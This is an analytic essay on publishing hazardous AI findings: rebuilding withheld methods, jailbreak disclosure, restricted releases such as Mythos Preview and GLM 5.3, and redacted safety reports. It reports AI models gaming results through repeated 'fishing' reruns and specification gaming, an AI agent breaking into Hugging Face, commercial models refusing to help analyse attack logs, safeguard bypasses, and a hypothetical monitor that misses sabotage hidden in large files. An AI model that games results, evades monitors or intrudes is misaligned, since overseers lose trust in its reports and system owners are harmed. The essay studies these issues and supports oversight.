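| An attack on Larder, from its patch | Run it on a private copy, within seconds | How to reach and use a flaw whose location is known | Some, though the best models now have much of it |
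| Lin's spectra | Compare the results with known spectra | Which of many statistical techniques to combine | Enough that three models missed a step |
| SDPO | Train a model and measure it, at the cost of many GPU-hours | Which of countless changes to training would help | A lot, since the paper's text was not enough |

A large number of possibilities is not much of an obstacle if testing each one takes little computation. The seeds left tens of millions of possible starting times, and a computer could try them all. If each training run in Epoch AI's experiment had used 100 GPU-hours (an invented figure), the whole budget would have allowed only 30 runs.

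Those trials are also harder to interpret. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, and both Sol and Fable 5 exploited this. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical experiments until one scored well, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as fishing. If a useless technique's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average.

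An honest researcher also has trouble telling whether a rebuilt method works, because a good score may be luck and a bad one may come from a mistake in the code. A mistake like that is perhaps why Fable 5.1 abandoned a technique that works. Someone attacking Larder, by contrast, knows the attack works once an archive has taken over the test machine.

Some findings about AI are easier to rebuild than SDPO. Anyone can check within seconds whether a certain kind of request gets past a chatbot's safeguards, so an author who describes the kind of request but withholds its exact wording is in much the same position as someone who publishes a software patch.

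### Knowing that a method works

A paper that leaves out its method still reveals that one exists. Bostrom made this point about the atomic bomb, and Chainguard's team may have benefited similarly from hearing that something was coming in PHP, because they then knew where to look. In research, a sound idea can fail several times before it works, so knowing that a method exists also gives readers a reason to keep trying.

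Suppose a researcher thinks a technique has a 20 percent chance of working at all, and that even a sound technique will show a gain in only 30 percent of attempts, because it is easy to build it wrongly. After *n* failures, the chance that the technique is sound has fallen to

(0.2 × 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>) / (0.2 × 0.7<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.8)

After five failures, someone who doesn't know whether the technique works would put the chance that it does at about 4 percent, and most people would sensibly try something else. Someone who has read that it works has no reason to stop, and has an 83 percent chance of success within the next five attempts.

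It is unclear how much knowing that a method works helps a model in practice. The title of Lin's paper stated that the spectra could be reconstructed, but three models still failed when that was all they had. However, they did not get repeated attempts, where this knowledge should help most. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO even though its training data probably included reports that SDPO works. For 26 years, people knew that some procedure must have produced the NSA's seeds, but their beliefs about that procedure led them to look for a joke.

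None of these cases separates the effect of knowing that a method works from the effect of knowing how it works. An experiment could do so by giving two groups of agents the same problem and budget, and telling only one group that somebody had already solved it. The difference in their success rates would measure how much the announcement alone helps.

### How long these results will last

Li and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's experiment became dated within months. By the time Epoch published it, the newest models' training data probably included SDPO, so Epoch could no longer use SDPO to test whether those models could invent such a technique. Each new round of the test needs a discovery that is not in the latest models' training data.

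Newer models are also getting better at the parts of this work that older ones failed at. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models do AI research without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, but they differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models on training an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly shortened an existing training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. Fable was also the best at exploiting gaps in the rules, so people still had to check its work.

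People who want to rebuild a method can also work with a model. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, even where AI systems run the experiments. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly such partnerships are improving. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on speeding up a training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

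Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in a report on Anthropic, estimated that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If models would have needed a year of progress at the old pace before they could reconstruct a withheld method, at the estimated new pace they would need about six months, with a range of four to nine months.

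Models will probably get better at guessing withheld methods faster than testing those guesses gets cheaper, because even an excellent model needs processors to find out whether a training technique works. But the 3,000 GPU-hours in Epoch AI's experiment cost only thousands of dollars, and many companies could afford a hundred times that. The need for testing will protect a method for long only if each trial takes far more computing than Epoch AI's experiment did, or requires equipment and time that money can't easily buy.

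## Publishing AI findings that carry hazards

Holding back an exploit makes sense when somebody is about to repair the software. Many hazardous findings about AI have no comparable fix. If a training technique makes models better at hacking, for example, no update can stop people from using it. How much a finder should publish therefore depends heavily on who, if anyone, can fix the problem.

### Sorting findings by who can repair them

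| Finding | Who can repair it | What withholding can gain | What defenders need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness in one company's hosted model | The company, for all users at once | Days or weeks until the repair | Full details for the company, and the type of weakness for everyone else afterwards |
| A weakness in many models, some of them open-weight | Each company for its own service, but nobody for downloaded copies | Time for the hosted services to make repairs | Working examples for developers, and a list of affected models for businesses that use them |
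| A measurement of a dangerous capability | Nobody, though the developer can restrict the model | Test tasks that stay usable | Scores, margins of error and the kind of task |
| A method that raises capability | Nobody | The time until others find it | The size and cost of the improvement |
| A hazard in another science, such as biology | A developer can limit a model's help, but the science remains | Possibly years, if few people could find it | Full details only for people who can build a countermeasure |

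The easiest case is a weakness in a model that one company runs on its own servers. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain kind of request gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The company can change the service for every user within hours, so a short period of secrecy can give it time to fix the weakness. Secrecy does little harm to other defenders, because they could not have fixed it themselves. But naming the kind of request may be enough for an attacker to exploit the weakness.

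A researcher who finds a prompt that gets past an AI model's safeguards should give the company the full details and publish nothing until the fix is ready. The company may block the exact wording she reported but miss close variants, so she should test some before she publishes. When she does publish, she can describe the type of weakness and how often the attack worked without printing a prompt that people can copy.

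A weakness shared by many models can persist after each company fixes its own service, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Attackers can practise on a downloaded copy without any company noticing, then try whatever works on the hosted services. Whoever finds such a weakness also has to tell more people, which makes a leak more likely.

Secrecy does little to protect downloaded copies of a model, since a skilled user can often remove the safeguards altogether. Businesses that have built products on those models still benefit from being warned promptly, because they can add their own filters.

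A measurement of a dangerous capability can direct attackers' attention, even though it gives them no method. Commey cites AISI estimates that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A petty criminal could use these figures to choose a model. But the case for publishing them is strong, because criminals can already compare the companies' price lists and defenders need to know that attacks are getting cheaper.

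AISI grades its narrower test tasks by the skill they demand, from technical non-expert to expert. Readers can use this scale to judge roughly how dangerous a model is without seeing the tasks. Keeping the tasks private also prevents them from entering training data and spoiling later tests. But readers have to trust the scores unless somebody independent has seen the tasks.

Withholding a method that raises capability only delays others until somebody else finds it. That may take a long time if each guess is expensive to test, as with the training technique that models failed to rebuild in Epoch AI's experiment. Most defenders can prepare for stronger attacks without the technical details if they know how much the method helps and how little it costs.

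### Reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers who find the first two kinds of weakness have often had nowhere suitable to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three remedies for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people use for many tasks. People who find flaws would report them on a standard form and follow agreed rules. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose model might have the same flaw.

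The third proposal matters most for weaknesses that many models share. Someone who reports such a weakness to only one company leaves the others exposed, and may reveal it to anyone who studies that company's fix. The centre would have the same problem with leaks as PHP's coordinators, though it would have fewer companies to tell.

Developers have adopted parts of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, an input that bypasses a model's safeguards on many different requests. These programmes were much narrower than Longpre and colleagues wanted, and OpenAI's required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Such an agreement keeps a working jailbreak private, but it also prevents the finder from pressuring a slow company by publishing.

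In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard promise of legal protection for AI research that its customers can adopt. Researchers are protected only when they test the systems of companies that offer it, and none of the ten American state bills that Disclose.io reviewed would protect them elsewhere. Researchers who find a weakness shared by several companies' systems can report it to CERT/CC, which published a note in April 2025 on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. At least one established centre therefore already does some of the coordination that Longpre and colleagues had in mind.

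### Harms without a patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against copying their disclosure norms from computer security, because better reporting doesn't help when there is nothing to fix. They argued that openness works well in computer security because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Another reason they gave is that attackers have a good chance of finding a software flaw themselves, which is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

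Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, which is expensive. Nuclear engineering differs even more from software, since a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

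Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would often resemble the master-key case, because AI can take the place of people in ordinary social life. They described criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software patch can remove that useful habit.

Software that detects AI output might help, but attackers can adapt to it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to develop such a detector. When they removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Even a good detector of artificial voices might require someone to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people's voices as artificial.

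They tentatively concluded that publishing would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, which could make a finding worth publishing even if doing so reduced security.

Several AI researchers had already made the opposite case. Rowan Zellers of the Grover team argued that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, and that studying one helps defenders. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, said researchers need access to these tools to guard against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the argument accounts for only the most capable attackers. A government may be able to repeat the research, but many other people can use a published result that they could not have discovered themselves. They called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

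AI models now help less skilled people apply a paper, which makes publication more dangerous, and help skilled people make the same discovery without it, which makes withholding less useful. The earlier results on rebuilding methods suggest that the first effect is currently stronger for expensive research, while software attacks are already much easier to rediscover.

Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted each researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good way to choose a common norm, because otherwise all researchers can use each other as an excuse to publish. It is a weaker guide for a company whose competitors will not follow the norm, because that company has to estimate how soon they will catch up.

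Their argument about patches also leads to different conclusions for different capabilities. Hacking caused the most alarm in 2026, and it mainly exploits software, which people can patch. Defenders who receive a model that hacks well can use it to find and remove flaws, but a model that imitates voices gives the people who receive it no comparable protection.

### Two biology papers and a missing sequence

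Biologists have faced similar decisions about publishing findings that carry hazards with no ready fix. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. On 20 December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

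The board's request was not binding, but the journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. The board reversed its advice at the end of March, after seeing revised versions. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, which also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. *Nature* published on 2 May and *Science* on 22 June, 134 and 185 days after the board's request.

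The delay gave people time to argue about the research, and flu scientists suspended similar experiments in the meantime, but it did not produce a vaccine or other protection. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September 2011, so the most important fact, that such a virus was possible, was public before the board intervened. The reversal came partly because officials had found no practical way to share the details selectively. Anyone planning to share an AI method only with trusted researchers should first build a way to do so.

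The second case had a clearer condition for ending secrecy. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against the toxin. They had consulted several government agencies, and their journal agreed to publish the sequence once a treatment was available.

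Federal researchers found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. They published the sequence at the end of 2014 and the antitoxin results in 2015. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given that Barash and Arnon believed no treatment existed, but it also kept most scientists from checking that belief. A finder who withholds something because there seems to be no defence should quickly give it to somebody who can test whether that is true.

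If an AI company discovers that its model gives dangerous answers about biology, it can block them at once, whereas nobody could change the virus or the toxin. But publishing those answers as evidence would undo much of the benefit of blocking them. The company can instead describe the safeguards and the overall test results, and share the answers only with people qualified to judge them.

### Withholding a whole model

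A developer can also withhold the system that produces dangerous answers. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible text, but withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It released the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey.

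By then, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. The comparison is weak because a software delay ends when a patch is ready, and nobody was developing an equivalent fix for fake news. The lack of a fix also makes it hard to say what the extra months achieved. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the largest model, which could mean that caution worked or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

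Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable, and Anthropic had a more specific plan for using the delay. In April 2026 it restricted the model to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch flaws before other people had a similar model. The main concern was the model's ability to build exploits. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, the model's predecessor, had turned Firefox flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. It later found that Mythos Preview could run arbitrary code by exploiting 21 of the 41 flaws in a browser engine benchmark.

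Critics soon said, prematurely, that the restriction had failed. SecureWorld's *Alert* argued that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, already performed in the same range as Mythos. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which had almost never built a working exploit. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) made the narrower, correct point that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, though finding bugs was not where Mythos had its greatest lead.

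The critics' claim became much stronger in August, when Z.ai released GLM 5.3. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview. If both models made 410 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in GLM's favour to about 7 points in Mythos Preview's. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because repeated attempts on the same flaw are not independent.

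This was only one test on browser engines, but four months is a short lead. On twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models typically took about eight months to match closed ones. They concluded that restricting the best models delays the spread of these abilities by only months.

Z.ai also withheld the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that Chinese developers' handling of such risks was becoming more sophisticated. At the patching speed assumed for Larder, however, most machines would still be vulnerable after two weeks.

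In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result is consistent with the general problem that a developer cannot supervise a model running on somebody else's computer.

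### What the four months achieved

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Finding a flaw protects users only once they have the patch, and maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic itself reported. Companies that search their own code do better; Lbath and colleagues describe three vendors that shipped many times more fixes than before. A period of restricted access therefore seems most useful when the people who receive the model also control the software.

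The restriction put defenders outside the programme at a disadvantage. Controls on hosted models can also hinder defenders, as an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people, shows. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into its systems, and its staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The refusals did nothing to stop the attacker, but this is one incident, and nobody knows how often such refusals happen.

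By October, some people who follow open models were also having doubts. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) called a run of serious disclosures that month, including PHP2Shell, the moment when AI's security risks began to materialise. PHP2Shell is poor evidence against open weights, because OpenAI and a firm working in its programme made two of the three known reports. But the disclosures do suggest that six months after Mythos Preview was announced, there were still many flaws for the next searcher to find.

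### Testing a model of who is delayed

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* sets out when restricting a model is better than releasing it. The calculation compares four policies by the expected value of

*W* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−ρ*t*</sup> [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the benefit from using the AI model at time *t*, and *H* is the harm, which grows as attackers gain capability relative to defenders and as petty misuse increases. *I* is a one-time loss from irreversible events, such as the release of weights that the developer cannot recall. The discount rate ρ makes later events count less. At the baseline rate of 0.35 a year, harm a year from now counts about 70 percent as much as harm today.

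Commey calculated the result for the baseline, then for thousands of other input combinations drawn from a moderate range and a wide one.

| Policy | Baseline result (higher is better) | Best policy, moderate range | Best policy, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
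| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with few restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not the probability that each policy is right. Giving selected defenders the model first, with a head start of 1.72 years, is the best policy at the baseline, but its lead over immediate release is only 0.045. The baseline assumes that the irreversible cost of safeguarded open weights is 0.38. If it were about 0.28, immediate release would do as well as the head start. No one has measured this cost well enough to choose between the two values.

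Events since April allow a better test of one part of the model, the chance that a defender deploys protection before attackers get a substitute and before public release:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

The head start lasts τ years. Defenders take 1/μ years on average to deploy protection, and sophisticated attackers take 1/λ years to find a substitute. In the baseline, defenders take about five months and attackers take 1.05 years, which gives a 72 percent chance of success over 1.72 years.

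If attackers instead need four months on average, as the arrival of GLM 5.3 might suggest, the chance falls to 45 percent. If defenders also take two years, it falls to 14 percent. A vendor patching its own code may be closer to the first case, and an overworked volunteer to the second. A longer head start would not help either much, because attackers would probably have a substitute long before it ended. Commey therefore recommends tying release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, because reaching a fixed date does not show that anyone is safer.

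The baseline gives a 27 percent chance of a substitute arriving within four months, so a single one arriving that soon does not refute it. The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, and that opportunistic attackers have almost no route to one. When Z.ai published the GLM 5.3 weights, all of these groups gained access to the same substitute at once.

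Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such common shocks. They matter a great deal for the policy. The strongest reason to restrict an AI model is to keep it from opportunistic attackers, but after a comparable open-weight release, restriction delays only those who cannot run the substitute or do not know about it. Hardware can still be an obstacle, as the developer of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. However, a criminal who can rent access to a hosted copy does not need to own the processors.

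A developer should review a restriction as soon as a comparable model appears. If the restricted model is no better at attack than one anyone can download, withholding it mainly deprives defenders. If it is still clearly better, or its safeguards stop people whom the downloadable model would help, some of the original case for restricting it remains.

### Warning people when no fix is coming

A finder who withholds everything else still has to decide whether to announce that the hazard exists. If the hazard is a software flaw, the finder can delay the warning until there is a patch, but for an AI method or a biological hazard, there may never be a fix.

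The best reason to publish a warning is that people can sometimes protect themselves even when the problem hasn't been fixed. A company warned about convincing imitations of its chief executive's voice can require staff to call back on a known number before sending money. A warning can also bring more researchers to the problem. The public report of a new botulinum toxin, for example, led other scientists to examine it and find that a treatment existed. Publishing also prevents a developer from hiding a danger to avoid bad publicity.

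However, the warning may be the part of the finding that helps an attacker most, as Chainguard's overnight search of PHP suggested. Competitors learn from announcements too. Z.ai trained GLM 5.3 specifically to find software flaws and presented it as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos. Z.ai might have done this anyway, but Anthropic's announcement had shown the goal was achievable.

A vague warning can also do harm, even if it helps no attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted the value of simply telling society to expect fake text, because people who become suspicious of everything may stop believing true reports. If the finder gives no evidence, readers cannot tell a real danger from an advertisement for a powerful product. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a badly configured publishing system leaked a draft announcement of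 Mythos Preview about two weeks early. The draft predicted models that would outpace defenders, but outsiders did not yet have test results with which to judge the claim.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose attackers would use the hazard for *h* days if nobody gave a warning, and that a warning lets them start *d* days earlier. If the daily harm is otherwise constant, the warning reduces total harm only if people who heed it prevent a share *s* of the harm, where

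*s* > *d* / (*h* + *d*)

If attackers would have a year to exploit the hazard anyway and a public warning gives them 30 more days, the warning needs to prevent only about 8 percent of the harm. If they would otherwise have had only 30 days, it must prevent half. If they would never have found the hazard, *h* is zero and the warning can only increase the harm.

Voice imitation passes this test easily, because criminals were bound to discover it and a simple precaution stops many attacks. A weakness shared by many chatbots may pass if the businesses using them can add filters. A new way to make a pathogen more dangerous will usually fail, since few people would have found it and the public can do almost nothing in response. A private report to health authorities, and to the developer if an AI model was involved, reaches most of the people who can act on it.

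## Redacted safety reports and outside checks

A health authority can act on a report even if nobody else sees the evidence. But when an AI company announces that its models pose little risk, outsiders need the evidence to decide whether to believe the company, and some of that evidence may be dangerous to publish.

Software researchers mostly avoid this problem because they eventually publish the details they withheld. Once the researcher who found the flaw in Larder publishes the archive that crashes it, anyone can run the file and confirm the flaw. A company that cuts a passage from a safety report may never restore it. Safety claims are also harder to check from partial evidence. One archive is enough to prove that Larder has a flaw, but a claim that a model is safe can be overturned by a single bad result, which the company may have left out. Readers cannot tell whether the company withheld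 a result to prevent harm or to avoid embarrassment.

### What evaluators saw and readers did not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, covers misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July. METR's reviewers read an internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

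The internal version included real examples of worrying behaviour and described how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. These examples led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker, and two ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier, than the public evidence suggested. They urged Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

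The missing evidence changed METR's reasons for its conclusion about the level of risk, but not the conclusion itself. If a model is safe mostly because it is not very capable, its successor may not be safe. A reader of the public report could have accepted Anthropic's conclusion and still been too confident about the next model.

In November, Anthropic withheld much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

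In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa gives an example of what redactions can hide. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell whether that estimate was 1.97 or 1.3.

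The difference matters when a company is close to a limit it set for itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, Brinsa reports. Keeping those details secret protects Anthropic's lead, and it may also protect the public if faster AI development is dangerous.

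Redactions do not always hide much. In March, METR examined five of them in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It considered what each one covered, whether the stated reason was sound, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm.

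The labels were less reliable. Anthropic had marked one passage as intellectual property when it contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought the label on another passage, which cited public safety, should also have cited operational security. Only someone who had read the passages could have noticed either problem.

Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. Anthropic had used a small staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found in May that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

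### A written reason for each redaction

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a procedure to stop researchers from citing hazards as an excuse for selective secrecy. The procedure starts with four levels of disclosure.

Fennel, an imaginary AI company, uses software that monitors its AI agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions. In tests, the software missed 30 of 100 staged acts of sabotage, 24 of them because it skips very large files. Fennel's safety report cites the monitoring as a reason to consider the agents safe, and Fennel wants to redact the part about large files.

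| Level | What Navaie's rule releases | What Fennel would release |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Code, data where legal, the test procedure and overall results, to everyone | The full results, including the cause of the 24 misses |
| L1 | The same material with hazardous details removed and the reason logged | The 30 misses, without the cause |
| L2 | The sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | The cause, to an evaluator who can repeat the tests |
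| L3 | The existence of the material and the reason for delay now, the rest later | The cause, once Fennel has fixed the monitor |

Fennel could use the last three together by publishing the number of misses now, showing an evaluator the cause, and telling everyone the cause once the monitor can read large files.

Each restriction needs approval from a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. In a company, the internal safety team can replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named external reviewer. If the company uses that claim to justify releasing a model, Navaie requires a standing body with recorded minutes, like the ethics boards that approve medical research.

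The committee then fills in and signs a form with five parts. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. Honest answers could easily reveal Fennel's secret.

| Part of the form | An answer that reveals the gap | A safer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | An agent could hide sabotage in a very large file | An agent or employee could avoid the monitor |
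| How likely and how serious the harm is | Nearly all large files get through | Serious, since the monitor missed 30 of 100 tests |
| Whether milder measures would work | Yes, remove every mention of file size | Yes, publish the number of misses and show an evaluator the cause |
| The disclosure level | L1 for the public and L2 for an evaluator | The same |
| A date or condition for reviewing the decision | When the monitor can read large files | 1 March |

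Navaie does not require the company to publish the whole form. A public log gives the disclosure level, the review date, the categories of withheld material and the committee members' names. Navaie also expects the basic reason to be public, so Fennel would need one version for the committee and a vaguer one for everyone else.

Even a vague entry can help someone find the gap. Suppose a dishonest employee can think of 20 equally likely weaknesses in the monitor, and the log entry narrows them to five. The chance of guessing correctly the first time rises from 5 to 20 percent. Unlike an attacker targeting Larder, the employee cannot practise on a private copy, and a wrong guess may trigger an alert. Fennel could check its wording by giving the entry to an AI model that has no other information about the case and asking it to guess the weakness, much as Lin and Sie gave models parts of an unpublished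 paper.

The form is most useful when Fennel has no good reason for secrecy. If the company also wanted to redact the 30 misses, it would have to explain how someone could misuse that number. That would be hard, because the number shows that the monitor is weak but not how to get past it.

Outsiders can appeal against a restriction, the choice of committee members or a missed review date. At least half of the committee that hears the appeal must be new. The review date gives outsiders the most leverage, as Project Zero's deadlines do, because anyone can see that a date has passed, while a challenger who has seen only a log entry will struggle to argue that a restriction is too broad. The procedure is still voluntary, though, and the first committee includes the lead researcher, who may have something to hide.

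### Evaluators inside the company

Published research on AI alignment seldom gets an outside check. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes a different kind of check, in which the company would give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions and evidence. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety itself because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It began by giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

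As 春夏冬 describes the arrangement, evaluators with the least access see only what Anthropic selects and need its approval to publish. METR's six-person team has the most access and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified and how much access it had. If the two disagree, readers will know about the dispute but may lack the evidence to settle it.

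METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. Every evaluator could include a similar statement as a simple safeguard, since it reveals almost nothing about the redacted text but lets readers know how much they are missing.

Deep access takes a lot of work. For one review of biological and chemical risks, the research organisation SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions over two months. Deciding who should pay is also a problem. Anthropic is directly funding evaluation work by the consultancy Accenture, although it says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or a government.

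Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants readers to be able to judge the science for themselves. Otherwise, readers could not tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Publication also involves scientists who would not profit from faster AI development.

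Cotra also argues that companies learn from one another mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Competitors' ability to learn from public documents is also why Anthropic made its November redactions. It is good for competitors to copy a better way to monitor AI agents, but copying a faster way to train them may increase the risk. A single redaction rule for evidence about both will therefore either hide useful safety work or spread methods that speed up AI development.

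Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

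The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals would discourage open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company has forbidden. Without the messages and the policy, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI's response was fair. A company can make such disputes less likely by agreeing in advance on what staff may share. Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models from what employees may share with METR's team. It encourages them to share everything else they would tell a colleague working on alignment risks.

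### Review before publication

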